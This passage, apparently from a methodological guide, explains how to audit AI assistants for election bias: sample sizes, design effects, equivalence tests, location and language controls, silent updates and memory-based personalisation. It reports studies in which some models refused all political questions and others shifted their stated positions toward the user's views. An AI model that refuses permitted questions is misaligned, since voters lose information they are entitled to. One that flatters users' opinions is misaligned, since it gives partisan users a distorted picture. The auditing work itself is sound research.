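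Auditors of assistants can solve this problem by comparing rates instead of pairs of answers. Hagar, who collected ten answers under each set of conditions, treats a single run as "a draw from a distribution". The auditor estimates each group's distribution from repeated answers and subtracts one group's rate from the other's, which gives the correct 20 points in the first example. A margin of error then replaces the noise floor. For a rate of 60% based on 100 independent answers, the margin is about ten points either way.

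Duplicate puppets are still useful as a check. Two groups of identically configured puppets should have the same rates apart from sampling error. If they don't, the accounts may differ in some hidden way, such as being assigned to different arms of an A/B test.

The margin for mention shares has to be calculated differently, because some answers contain many more mentions than others. Sielinski used the bootstrap. From a sample of 200 answers, a computer draws 200 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the share. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In one of Sielinski's examples, Tom's Guide had about 9.5% of the citations for running gear (interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World had 6% (interval 4% to 8%). Because the intervals overlap, Sielinski concludes that the two are statistically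 tied. Overlap is an unreliable test, since two shares can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. The conclusion is probably right here, because the intervals imply a standard error of about two points for the difference, and the gap is only 3.5 points. An auditor comparing Adams with Baker should bootstrap the difference between their shares.

### An assistant that tosses a coin

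If an assistant chose at random, with equal probability, whether to name Adams or Baker first, each answer would favour one of them, but on average both would come first equally often.

A voter who asks once sees only one answer. If coming first makes a candidate more attractive, that answer influences the voter, even if someone else sees the opposite order. If the assistant chooses the order by coin flip, these effects mostly cancel out across the election. Suppose a candidate gains two extra votes for every 100 people who see that candidate first. If 10,000 people ask, each candidate comes first for about 5,000 of them and gains about 100 votes, and these gains typically differ by only about two votes. If the assistant instead puts Adams first 60% of the time, Adams gains about 120 votes and Baker about 80, and this lead of 40 grows in proportion to the number of people who ask.

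An assistant can do no better than to order names at random, because one name has to come first. Some US states rotate the order of names on ballots for the same reason.

Omission is different because an assistant can name every candidate. If a coin flip decided which of two candidates an answer mentioned, they would still have equal visibility on average, and the effects on their votes might cancel, but each voter would hear about only one of them. An audit should therefore report each candidate's average visibility, which matters most to the election, and the percentage of answers that leave out a candidate, which matters most to the person asking.

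The cancellation also requires a separate toss for each voter. Suppose an assistant tossed the coin once a day, perhaps because its answers followed that morning's top article. It would be even-handed over a month but would name the same person first to everyone who asked on election day. If it tossed once per account, as in an A/B test, voters who asked again for a second view would keep getting the same answer.

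### How many answers an audit needs

The number depends on how small a difference the auditor wants to detect and how often the auditor is willing to be wrong. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding one that does (the power). To distinguish a true rate p₁ from a fixed baseline p₀, the number of independent answers is:

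n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. For the 60–40 assistant and a baseline of 50%, n is about 194. Halving the difference roughly quadruples n, so distinguishing 55% from 50% requires an n of about 780.

Comparing two groups of puppets takes more answers because both rates are uncertain:

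n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If one group's true rate is 60% and the other's is 50%, this gives about 385 answers per group, or 770 in all.

#### Repeats of the same question

Both formulas assume independent answers, but answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. The assistant might nearly always put Adams first when asked "Who is running?", perhaps because Adams is the incumbent, and Baker first when asked "Who would lower my taxes?" Researchers would learn little about how the assistant handles election questions in general by collecting ten more answers to either question.

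The within-question correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if every question has the same underlying rate and 1 if each question always gets the same answer. With an average rate near 50%, a ρ of 0.3 means that the questions' own rates have a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. If the auditor collects m answers to each question, the total must increase by a factor known as the design effect:

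design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten answers per question and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. This raises the required sample from 194 answers to about 718, or 72 questions. The table shows how the requirement changes with the number of repeats, rounded up to whole questions.

| Answers per question | Questions | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 194 |
| 5 | 86 | 430 |
| 10 | 72 | 720 |
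| 20 | 65 | 1,300 |
| 50 | 61 | 3,050 |

Going from 10 to 50 repeats per question reduces the number of questions needed by only 11 and requires 2,330 more answers. The auditor needs at least 59 questions, however many times each is repeated. If good questions are easy to write, asking many of them a few times each requires fewer answers overall. But with only one answer per question, the auditor can't tell whether an assistant is unpredictable or treats different questions differently.

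The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and the pilot should provide a better estimate. Clustering doesn't matter if the auditor cares about just one question. In that case, 194 independent answers to "Who is running for Senate in Ohio?" are enough, but they support a conclusion about that question only.

### Asking both groups the same questions

An auditor who compares two groups of puppets can avoid much of this problem by asking both groups the same questions. If "Who is running?" favours Adams in both groups, that preference disappears when the auditor subtracts one group's rate from the other's.

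Asking both groups the same questions greatly reduces the number of answers needed. With ten answers per question and a ρ of 0.3, detecting the difference between 60% and 50% would take about 1,425 answers per group if each group got different questions. With the same questions, it would take about 270 answers per group, or 27 questions. That is fewer than the 385 needed with independent answers, because differences between questions no longer add to the noise.

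This calculation assumes that the treatment changes the answers to every question by the same amount. But moving a puppet from Columbus to Cleveland might change the answers to "Who is campaigning near me?" by 40 points and not change the answers to "Who is running?" at all. Asking the same questions under both conditions does not cancel this variation, because it is part of the effect the auditor is measuring. If the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, the audit needs about 45 questions instead of 27.

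Hagar paired each answer written with a memory about the user to one written without a memory, by the same model, for the same question and with the search results in the same order. To test for an effect, Hagar used a paired randomisation test, which randomly swaps the labels "memory" and "no memory" within pairs and recalculates the average difference, 100,000 times. If the labels make no difference, the real result should look like a typical shuffled one. The p-value is roughly the fraction of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

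Hagar used only five questions and calculated the margins of error by resampling answers within each question. The margins therefore show how precisely the experiment measured the effect on those five questions, and the effect on a sixth might be different. Nearly all the main results held when Hagar dropped each question in turn, but five questions are still a small sample of what voters ask.

### Tests that count questions

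Damião and colleagues tested their results twice, once treating every search result or answer as independent and once giving each question equal weight. They note that bots sending the same query from the same place at the same time probably receive the result of one algorithmic decision, and call these bots "technical replicas". The variance between replicas was typically less than 5% of the variance between questions, which implies a within-question correlation of about 0.95. Extra bots therefore added almost no information about the average across questions.

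Whether ChatGPT's excess of radical-right mentions is statistically significant depends on the test. In the pooled data, radical-right parties received 13 percentage points more than an equal fifth of its party mentions, a significant excess. When each question counted equally, the excess was 15 points but not significant.

For sets of at least 30 questions, Damião and colleagues used a beta-binomial test. An ordinary binomial test assumes that every question has the same underlying rate. The beta-binomial model instead gives each question its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The average rate μ and the within-question correlation are then:

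μ = α/(α + β)

ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

The test fits this model twice, once with μ free and once with μ fixed at the baseline. The spread between questions can vary in both fits. If the fit with μ free matches the data much better, the average rate probably differs from the baseline.

A sign-flip permutation test was used for 3 to 29 questions. For example, an assistant's answers to four questions might exceed the baseline for Adams by 30, 20, 15 and 10 points. If there were no overall lean, each deviation would be equally likely to be negative, so the test flips the signs at random and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Four signs have 16 possible combinations, and only two of them, all positive and all negative, give an average that far from zero, so the p-value is 2/16, or 0.125.

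However large the deviations are, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625 with five questions and higher with four. It takes at least six questions to get below 0.05. Damião and colleagues' American test of political issues had only four or five questions per assistant, so it could not have found a significant result. Copilot's answers to these questions never mentioned any issue from one of the five categories, and even this, the most extreme under-representation possible, was not significant.

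The European test could do better because it combined five countries using Stouffer's method, which converts each country's result into a z-score and pools them:

Z = Σ √N_c · z_c / √(Σ N_c)

Here z_c is the z-score for country c and N_c is its number of questions. Several weak results in the same direction can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Their independence is doubtful for ChatGPT, because Austria and Germany had the same questions in the same language, and the researchers indicated the country to the assistant mainly through language.

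### Testing many candidates and claiming equality

An audit that tests each of 20 candidates at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. Hagar corrected for this with Holm's method, as did Damião and colleagues. The method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. It stops at the first failure, and all remaining tests fail too. If the p-values for Adams, Baker and Cole are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, Adams passes because 0.01 is below 0.05/3. Baker fails because 0.03 is above 0.05/2, so Cole fails as well.

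The correction makes each difference harder to detect, so the auditor has to plan for a larger sample. With three candidates and the strictest of Holm's thresholds, the required number of independent answers rises from 194 to 259. The auditor should also list the comparisons in advance, because nobody can correct for unreported tests.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that an assistant treats candidates equally. With 20 answers, a standard test would miss a 60–40 split between two candidates about 87% of the time, so a company that wanted a clean result could commission a small audit.

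To support a claim of equality, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first chooses a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter, such as five points either side of 50%. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a rate of 45% or lower and a rate of 55% or higher. If both succeed, the auditor can report that the rate is within the margin. In practice, the auditor checks that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%.

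If the true rate is exactly 50%, an 80% chance of passing requires about 857 independent answers. With ten answers per question and a ρ of 0.3, the number rises to about 3,170. Most of the increase over 194 comes from the narrow margin, since a ten-point margin would require only about 215 independent answers. But with that margin, an assistant could name Adams first 59% of the time and still pass, given enough answers. Choosing the margin is therefore partly a political judgment about how much imbalance is acceptable, and the auditor should defend the choice before seeing the data. An auditor who can't collect thousands of answers can still publish the confidence interval, which shows how large an imbalance might remain.

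## Controlling for location and time

Collecting more answers reduces chance error, but it doesn't correct for unintended differences between the groups being compared. An audit that compares voters in Columbus with voters in Cleveland needs puppets that differ only in location, and an assistant that detects where they are. Both groups also have to use the same version of the assistant, with the same day's news available to it. Search auditors could arrange most of this and check the location on the results page. With assistants, location can affect the answer in more ways, and there may be nothing on the screen to confirm which location was used.

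### Location in search audits

*Location, Location, Location* (Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues, 2015) measured how Google's mobile search results changed with distance. The study covered 59 places in the United States at three scales: the centres of 22 states, 22 counties in Ohio, and 15 voting districts in Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland. The counties were about 100 miles apart on average and the districts about one mile. The 240 queries were 120 politicians' names, 87 controversial topics such as "gay marriage", and 33 local terms such as "hospital" and "KFC".

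A phone's browser can report its GPS coordinates to a website. The researchers' script replaced these coordinates with others, so machines with neighbouring IP addresses could appear to be anywhere. Otherwise, they kept the controls from the earlier Google experiments, including simultaneous queries and the 11-minute wait. They also cleared all cookies after each query so that Google would not carry over the previous location. To measure the noise floor, they sent each query twice at the same time from each location and compared the two pages.

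For local terms, 18% to 34% of the results varied with location after subtracting the noise, and the differences grew with distance. For politicians and controversial topics, the differences barely exceeded the noise. Politicians with common names, such as "Tim Ryan", were exceptions, probably because the name could refer to several people.

To check that Google was using the coordinates and not the IP address, the researchers gave 50 machines across the country the same coordinates and had them send identical queries. 94% of the results were identical. But the queries were on controversial topics, whose results hardly varied by place, so the results might have been nearly as similar if Google had used each machine's IP address instead. A local query such as "hospital" would have been a harder test. The location that Google displayed at the bottom of the page was more convincing evidence,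 because it matched the coordinates the script had supplied.

In *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results*, Perreault, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger audit, with 161 election queries from 872 towns and cities around the 2022 midterms. They compared the location printed on each page of results with the intended one and dropped 86 places where they found errors. That left 786 places and nearly 3.5 million pages.

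They then checked whether the government websites in the results served the area where the search took place. State, county and local government sites served a different area in 71% of cases, and county sites did so in 92%. Over 94% of the appearances of the Wake County, North Carolina, site were in searches from other states. The correct sites usually ranked higher, with a median rank of 3 compared with 7 for the wrong ones, so the harm to voters was probably smaller than the percentages suggest.

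Perreault and colleagues knew from the label that Google had the right location when it showed the wrong county's website. If an assistant gives an Ohio voter Pennsylvania's candidates, an auditor without such a label can't tell whether the assistant misused the voter's location or never received it.

### How an assistant learns where a user is

| Signal | How it reaches the assistant | How an auditor can control it |
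|---|---|---|
| IP address | Every connection reveals one, and databases match it to an approximate place | Connect each puppet through a residential proxy in the intended town |
| Device location | The browser or app sends coordinates if the user gives permission | Refuse permission for every puppet, or send matching coordinates |
| Account data | The user supplies a phone number, billing address or region setting | Give every account details that fit its location |
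| Memory | The assistant stores a place from an earlier conversation | Use new accounts with memory off |
| The question | The user names a state or town | Use the same wording in every condition |
| Language | The user's language suggests a country or community | Use one language, or vary it separately |

Metaxa and Engler (2026) note in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that memory features can store location, among other facts. Turning memory off removes that location signal but not the others.

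The signals can also conflict. A puppet might have an IP address in Cleveland, a California phone number and a memory of a conversation about Columbus, and an outsider can't predict which the assistant will follow. The simplest solution is to make the signals agree, but this isn't always possible. Damião and colleagues found that their proxy supplier had few addresses in Republican-leaning American counties, so they added a second supplier. That was sensible, but using one supplier for Republican counties and another for Democratic ones would introduce a second difference between the groups.

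### Checking that a location setting works

An auditor can adapt the 94% check to assistants by asking a question whose answer depends on the user's location. The auditor should count correct answers instead of identical ones, since an assistant's answers vary anyway.

An auditor who sets location through the browser's coordinates can check the setting with two tests. In the first, 50 puppets on machines in different states all receive the coordinates of Columbus, Ohio, and ask, "Where is my county's election office?" If the setting works, every answer should give the office in Franklin County, where Columbus is. In the second, one machine sends the same question with the coordinates of 50 different towns, and each answer should give the office for that town's county. If the answers match the machines' actual locations instead, the IP address is overriding the setting. If 48 of 50 answers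 are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 86% to just over 99%.

Asking the assistant where the user is would be a weaker test, because the assistant might not state the location even if its search tool uses it.

The auditor needs to run the check in a separate conversation, after asking the election question. If the check came first in the same conversation, the county's name would become part of the model's input and could change the answer about the election. The auditor should repeat the check in every wave (scheduled round of data collection), use a rule fixed in advance to exclude puppets that fail it, and publish the number excluded.

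If puppets in Columbus and Cleveland get the same answers about the Senate race, and both groups can find their own election office, then location probably doesn't matter much for that question. Without the election office check, the answers might match only because the location setting failed.

### Location's effect on the search and on the text

Location can change which pages the search tool returns, either because the tool receives the location directly or because the model adds "Columbus" to its search query. It can also change what the model writes from the same pages, for example by leading it to emphasise a candidate's local roots.

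To separate these effects, an auditor can save the pages retrieved for each city and give the model every combination of pages and stated location. Suppose Baker's mention share comes out as follows:

| Location in the model's input | Pages retrieved for Columbus | Pages retrieved for Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Columbus | 40% | 25% |
| Cleveland | 36% | 20% |

Baker's share is 40% for a Columbus voter and 20% for a Cleveland voter, a difference of 20 points. Changing only the pages lowers the share by 15 points in the first row and 16 in the second, an average of 15.5. Changing only the stated location lowers it by 4 points in one column and 5 in the other, an average of 4.5. The two averages add up to the total difference, most of which comes from the search.

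This experiment requires an open harness like Hagar's, because an outsider can't replace the pages that ChatGPT's search tool returns. In a consumer app, the auditor can compare the cited pages and, if the app allows it, repeat the question with search turned off. Both checks are weaker than the experiment, because the assistant may have read pages it didn't cite, and a model without search results may write a very different kind of answer.

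### Language and place

In their European audit of assistants, Damião and colleagues mostly used language as a stand-in for location, asking in Polish for Poland and in Portuguese for Portugal. They collected about 45% of the European answers by hand, using one local IP address per country. A difference between the Polish and Portuguese answers could therefore come from the country or the language. The same is true of the refusal rates, which varied substantially between countries.

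The U.S. part of the study dropped the county comparison for assistants because earlier research provided no evidence that location within a country affects their output. That is weak grounds for assuming no effect, especially if few researchers have looked for one. The assumption does little harm for questions about the presidential election, which has the same main candidates everywhere. It would fail for "Who is running in my district?", because the correct answer depends on the user's location.

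The language of a question can change an AI assistant's answer about the same election. In *AI chatbot accountability in the age of algorithmic gatekeeping*, Kuai, Brantner and colleagues (2025) questioned Microsoft Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in five languages. The answers differed significantly between languages in accuracy, use of sources and how well they met standards of impartiality.

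The clearest evidence comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), which tested six models on questions about voting in ten US states. The researchers asked each question in English and Spanish, with the location set to the same state both times. Of the answers to ordinary voters' questions, 71% were accurate and complete in English and 55% in Spanish. (One passage in the report gives the gap as 14 points instead of 16.) Every model did worse in Spanish, but GPT-5.5 fell only from 89% to 82%, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%.

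The researchers collected only one answer to each prompt from each model in each language. That is too few to say much about a single question, but the overall comparison uses 900 answers in each language, and chance is very unlikely to produce a 16-point gap in a sample that large. The gap also depended on the task. When prompts contained false or misleading claims about elections, the models refuted them 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish.

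de la Fuente and colleagues measured accuracy, not candidates' visibility. Still, about 64% of the decline in Spanish came from answers that were incomplete or unclear, including partial lists of accepted identity documents. If the same thing happens with lists of candidates, minor candidates will probably be the ones who disappear. An auditor who used Spanish to represent a heavily Hispanic county could then mistake a language problem for unequal treatment of that county.

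To separate the effect of language from that of location, an audit has to vary them independently, for example by asking in English and Spanish from both Arizona and Ohio. AI Forensics' *Algorithmic Auditing of LLM-based search engines (AALLM)* (2024) describes software that can vary the two this way when questioning Copilot. It translates each prompt into the chosen languages and sends it through a proxy in the chosen country. In its first use, the software turned 119 templates into 11,164 prompts covering five countries and five languages.

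### A region stated in the prompt

Another substitute is to tell the model where the voter lives. Miyazaki and Hall (2026) did this for *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* in the week before Japan's Lower House election of February 8, 2026. Using APIs with web search on, they asked five models which of 11 named parties an invented voter should support. Each prompt gave the voter's gender, one of 11 electoral regions, and whether the voter lived in an urban or rural area. Most also gave a left- or right-leaning opinion on one of 12 issues. The combinations made 1,100 prompts, which the researchers sent to each model once a day for seven days (five for one model), for a total of 36,300 queries.

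The voter's opinions mattered far more than the voter's other traits. Opposing a change to the constitution, for example, raised the chance of a recommendation for the Communist Party by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Gender changed the chance of a recommendation for the governing Liberal Democrats by 0.5 to 7 points. Other parties held views similar to the Communist Party's, so Miyazaki and Hall looked for an explanation in the sources. The Communist Party's website and newspaper are open to AI systems, while major Japanese newspapers block them.

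The regions made little difference. The paper reports 100 regional effects on the recommendation rates of these two parties, each relative to Tokyo. About seven are individually statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about five. The largest was a 9-point increase for the Liberal Democrats in Hokuriku-Shinetsu with GPT-4o Mini. It is nearly four standard errors from zero, so it is probably real, but it appeared in only one model.

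This result is weak evidence that location doesn't affect assistants' recommendations, for three reasons. Every prompt listed the same 11 parties, so region could not affect which parties were on the ballot. The voters' opinions also limited how much region could matter. If a model recommends the Communists to nearly everyone who opposes changing the constitution, moving the voter to Hokkaido can't have much effect. Region would be easiest to detect among voters with no stated opinion, but for each region and model there were at most 28 such prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 19 points.

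Naming a region in the prompt tests how the model responds to a statement about where the voter lives, not how it responds to a location taken from the IP address or device. The named region may not affect the search tool unless the model includes it in its query, and real users may never mention where they live. The auditor can test both signals by adding a condition in which the prompt names no place and only the IP address or device location varies.

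### Waves and the order of questions

Simultaneous queries control for time in audits of assistants, as they did for search engines, because any change in the news or the product affects both groups at once. In each wave, the Columbus and Cleveland puppets send the same question at the same moment, then start new conversations and send the next one.

The order of the questions should be random and change from wave to wave. Perreault and colleagues started at two in the morning each day and worked through the locations in a fixed order until evening, so some places always came before others. That probably mattered little for government websites, which don't change much during a day. But if an audit of candidates' visibility used a fixed order and campaigns released their news at noon, the places later in the list would always get fresher news. Random order also keeps any carry-over, and any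 effect of reaching a usage limit, from falling on the same questions every time.

The auditor also has to decide how to divide the answers among waves. Answers in one wave share the same news and the same version of the product, so they tend to resemble each other, just as answers to the same question do. If the correlation within a wave is 0.05, then 500 answers from five waves of 100 have a design effect of 5.95 and carry about as much information as 84 independent answers. The same 500 answers from 25 waves of 20 carry about as much as 256. The number of waves matters most for estimates of a candidate's average visibility during a campaign. In a comparison between two places, wave effects that are equal for both groups cancel out.

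Waves should start well before the events the auditor expects to matter. Metaxa and Engler point out that if nobody asked an assistant a question last week, nobody can find out now how it would have answered then. An auditor who begins after the first debate, for example, has no earlier answers to compare with later ones.

### Campaign events and silent updates

Suppose an assistant names Baker first in 40% of its answers until October 21 and in 60% from the next day on. Baker won a televised debate on the evening of the 21st, and articles about it filled the search results. That night, the company also changed the model without announcing it. Either event could have caused the increase, so an auditor with only these answers can't tell which one did.

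Other questions and systems can help to separate the two explanations, if the auditor has been tracking them all along:

| What the auditor checks | If the debate caused the jump | If a model update caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about past elections | No change | Answers may change |
| Other races | Little change | Similar changes are likely |
| Other companies' assistants | Similar changes, if they search the web | No change |
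| The same model without search | No change | Similar changes are likely |
| The new model with web pages saved before the debate | The old pattern returns | The new pattern remains |

Other races also allow a rough estimate of how much of the jump is due to each cause:

debate effect = change in Baker's race − average change in the other races

If Baker's rate rose by 20 points, and the rate for comparable candidates in five other races rose by an average of 12, the debate accounts for about 8 points. This assumes that the update would have affected Baker's race as much as the others, so the auditor should choose races of the same kind before the campaign starts.

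Some reference questions have to be about elections. In February 2026, Google's AI began to answer election questions with only lists of links, while its answers on other subjects apparently stayed the same. An auditor whose reference questions covered only arithmetic and geography would have missed the change.

For each answer, the auditor should also log the model name and version that the product displays or the API returns. A change of name is good evidence of an update, but an unchanged name doesn't rule one out. According to Metaxa and Engler, companies often announce new models but are inconsistent about disclosing changes to system prompts, and they may adjust a model without saying so.

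Even announced changes can fall in the middle of an audit. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reported on October 20, two weeks before the midterms, that voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works was live in ChatGPT. The information covers registration, deadlines and polling places, so it may not have affected candidates' visibility, but an auditor comparing early October with the final week would have to check. The announcement also shows only that the change had taken effect by October 20, not exactly when.

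An event may cause a model update. Metaxa and Engler run AI Watchman, a system that sends language models questions on hundreds of social and political topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5's refusal rate on prompts about abortion rose, then returned to normal a week later. OpenAI may have tightened its rules because of the debate, or the timing may be a coincidence. The checks in the table could detect the change in the model's behaviour, but not its cause.

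### A near-daily record of the 2024 campaign

The largest test of these controls so far is *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), an MIT project that tracked how models described the candidates from July 23 to November 12, 2024. Eight of the 12 models had no web access, so the day's news could not affect their answers directly.

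The researchers wrote 158 questions whose answers should not change during the campaign, such as those about a candidate's voting record before 2024, and 415 whose answers might change, such as those about controversies involving a candidate. They asked each of these in 22 ways. They also included 32 questions on mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, whose answers should not change even if a company changes its election rules.

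To compare such varied answers, they used software that converts each text into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how far each day's embedding **u** was from the average **v** for the same model and question:

cosine distance = 1 − (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A lasting change in the answers appears as a step in the graph of distance over time.

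The researchers found three clear step changes in the models' answers but could explain only one. GPT-4o's answers shifted on October 2, when OpenAI moved the API to a newer version of the model, and no other model's answers shifted at the same time. The step change on September 24 has no known cause.

The step on September 3 appeared in several models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but not in Google's Gemini. The models had no web access, so news can't explain it, and two rival companies are unlikely to have changed several models on the same day. The researchers' software is a more likely cause. Their Perplexity model also changed version on September 3, so somebody may have edited the querying program that day. Cen and colleagues do not suggest this explanation, but they did trace another step, in mid-October, to their own methods. They had capped the length of answers to save money, and more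 answers from the web-connected GPT-4o began to reach the limit. Auditors should therefore log changes to their own programs as carefully as changes to the model.

The project also shows that sorting questions by type isn't enough to explain why a model's answers changed. Around September 24, the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without web access changed its answers to questions that campaign events might affect, but not to the others. An auditor relying only on question type would have attributed the change to the campaign, even though this model had no access to information about it.

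Most of the changes were small. Before September 3, Claude typically answered a question about the popular vote by saying that an accurate prediction was impossible, and afterwards it apologised and said it couldn't predict the result. Embeddings can detect this kind of rephrasing but, like the Jaccard index, don't show whether any candidate gained visibility.

The project cost about $33,500, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. It used APIs even though most voters use chatbots, partly because the chatbots limited how many questions a user could ask. It was also hard at the time to stop chatbots from using past conversations, so the researchers would have had to create new accounts every day to keep one day's questions from affecting the next day's answers.

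## Personalisation by user history, stated identity and memory

Cen and colleagues wanted to keep past conversations out of their data, but many voters get answers shaped partly by their own past conversations. Search auditors assumed that a sock puppet's profile could stand for real users. That assumption was fairly safe for Google, because Hannák and colleagues found that a month of scripted searches and clicks had no measurable effect on the results. It is much less safe for an assistant that adds facts about the user to the model's input.

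An auditor can leave a puppet's profile empty or fill it in one of three ways:

| Puppet | How the auditor sets it up | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank account | A new account with no conversations and memory off | Effects of location, wording and time, with no profile to complicate them | How answers change once the assistant has information about the user |
| Built-up history | The puppet holds scripted conversations before asking about the election | Whether the assistant picks up a user's politics from ordinary talk and changes its answers | Which remark caused the change |
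| Stated identity | The question says who is asking, as in "I'm a Republican. Who is running for Senate?" | How the model responds to a known label or opinion | What happens to users who never mention their politics |
| Inserted memory | The researcher stores a note about the user, such as "The user identifies as a Republican" | The effect of one known fact that the question leaves out | Whether the product would have stored that fact by itself |

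### Why few users are blank

In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined about 1,200 ChatGPT histories that users had donated for research. Of these users, 766 (about 64%) had at least one stored memory, and those 766 averaged 16 each. Only 0.6% of the memories showed any sign that the user had asked ChatGPT to save them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a study of 80 users, found that ChatGPT had created 96% of their memories without being asked.

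People who donate their histories may be heavier users than average, so 64% could be too high for the general public. But the share is probably growing. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes an update that has ChatGPT build its picture of a user from past conversations, and Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that free accounts will get it too. With the update, ChatGPT also makes more use of what it stores. Its score for factoring in personal preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, according to The Decoder, so 2025 audits of memory may understate its current effect.

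A blank account may even get a different product from the one logged-in users get. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, describes Google's February 2026 switch from written election answers to links alone as a change in incognito mode. If logged-in users still got summaries, many voters never saw the change that States United recorded.

Blank puppets are still the right choice for comparing Columbus with Cleveland, since an empty profile can't differ between the two groups. Their results apply most directly to people who are new to the product or have turned memory off. An auditor should open new accounts for the puppets instead of clearing old ones. According to OpenAI's help pages, changing the memory setting doesn't delete the chat history, and improved memory can draw on past chats.

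A sock puppet whose only memory is its party affiliation is not typical of real users. About 65% of the memories in Garimella's sample contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style, such as wanting concise replies.

### Stated identities and built-up histories

Stating an identity in the question is the easiest way to give a puppet a profile, and it works with any model. Miyazaki and Hall did this with their invented Japanese voters. A label such as "I'm a Republican" can change the answers in different ways from an opinion such as "I think abortion should be illegal". Real users tend to reveal their politics gradually, through remarks about other things.

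In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) imitated this with 7,500 scripted conversations. In each, the puppet greeted the model, explained why a topic was on its mind, gave its views over several messages and said thank you. It then asked the test question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, the puppets ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, with an undecided one in the middle. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each combination of model, topic and identity. An answer that described both sides without taking a position counted as a refusal.

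The six models behaved very differently on abortion:

- GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), these averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones.
- Google's Gemma refused all 900 times.
- Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else.
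- Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral usually refused, but the positions they did take moved towards the user's.

Scoring refusals as 5 would make most of these models look centrist. An election auditor would make the same mistake by reporting one refusal rate for all users, because an assistant that answers only some voters makes candidates visible only to those voters.

An audit using only blank puppets would have missed much of this. When the puppet asked about abortion without any prior conversation, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral refused essentially every time. After a conversation, DeepSeek and Mistral answered nearly a quarter of the time. But the blank puppet had neither revealed any views nor made small talk, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The undecided puppet is a better control because it chatted for just as long.

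Timoneda also asked about pineapple on pizza, a topic where agreeing with the user carries no risk for a company. All six models moved towards the user's taste. A question like this is a useful check in any audit of personalisation, as asking for the local election office is in an audit of location. If the puppet's views don't affect a model's answer even about pizza, the model may not have picked up the profile, and a finding of equal treatment on politics would mean little.

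These results concern opinions on issues, so they don't show whether a conservative and a liberal would see different candidates. Timoneda also reached the commercial models through APIs and put each puppet's whole history into one conversation, whereas a real user's history may span months. Even with a fixed script, the auditor doesn't fully control the history, because the model's replies become part of it. By the time the puppet last stated its views on abortion, DeepSeek's replies already averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones. Two puppets with the same script can therefore reach the test question after different conversations, which is another reason to repeat the whole conversation, not just the final question.

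### Memories inserted by researchers

Getting a consumer app to store a particular memory can be difficult. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tried to give one ChatGPT account memories of Democratic views and another memories of Republican views on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes. Repeating statements of these views ten times stored nothing. They report that ChatGPT saved the Democratic views after about 16 prompts when they discussed them instead, but the Republican account took nearly 50. After 30 prompts opposing diversity programmes and expressing concern about vaccines, ChatGPT was still giving counterarguments, so the researchers told it directly to remember both views.

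The two accounts therefore differed both in their politics and in how much they had argued with ChatGPT. If ChatGPT used the chat history as well as the saved notes, either difference could have affected the answers.

The researchers then asked eight questions and found that the answers matched each persona's politics. Asked how to improve America, the assistant proposed more diversity initiatives to the Democratic account and emphasised American values and local businesses to the Republican one. But the researchers asked most questions only once, and the word overlap between answers gives little reason to rule out chance. Measured by average Jaccard index, the Republican account's answers were about as similar to the Democratic account's (0.24) as to those from an account given the same Republican views through custom instructions, a text box in which users describe themselves (0.23). Duplicating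 each account and repeating the questions would have shown how much of the difference was due to chance.

#### TRACE

Hagar avoided the storage problem by writing the memory directly into the model's input. TRACE, Hagar's software for experiments on AI agents, runs a model inside an open harness and changes one component at a time. For the midterm experiment, TRACE put a short memory in a hidden message just before the question.

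One of the ten conditions had no memory. In the other nine, the memory stated one of the following:

- The user identifies as a Republican, or as a Democrat.
- The user works as a college professor, or as a real estate broker. (In the US, professors lean Democratic and brokers lean Republican.)
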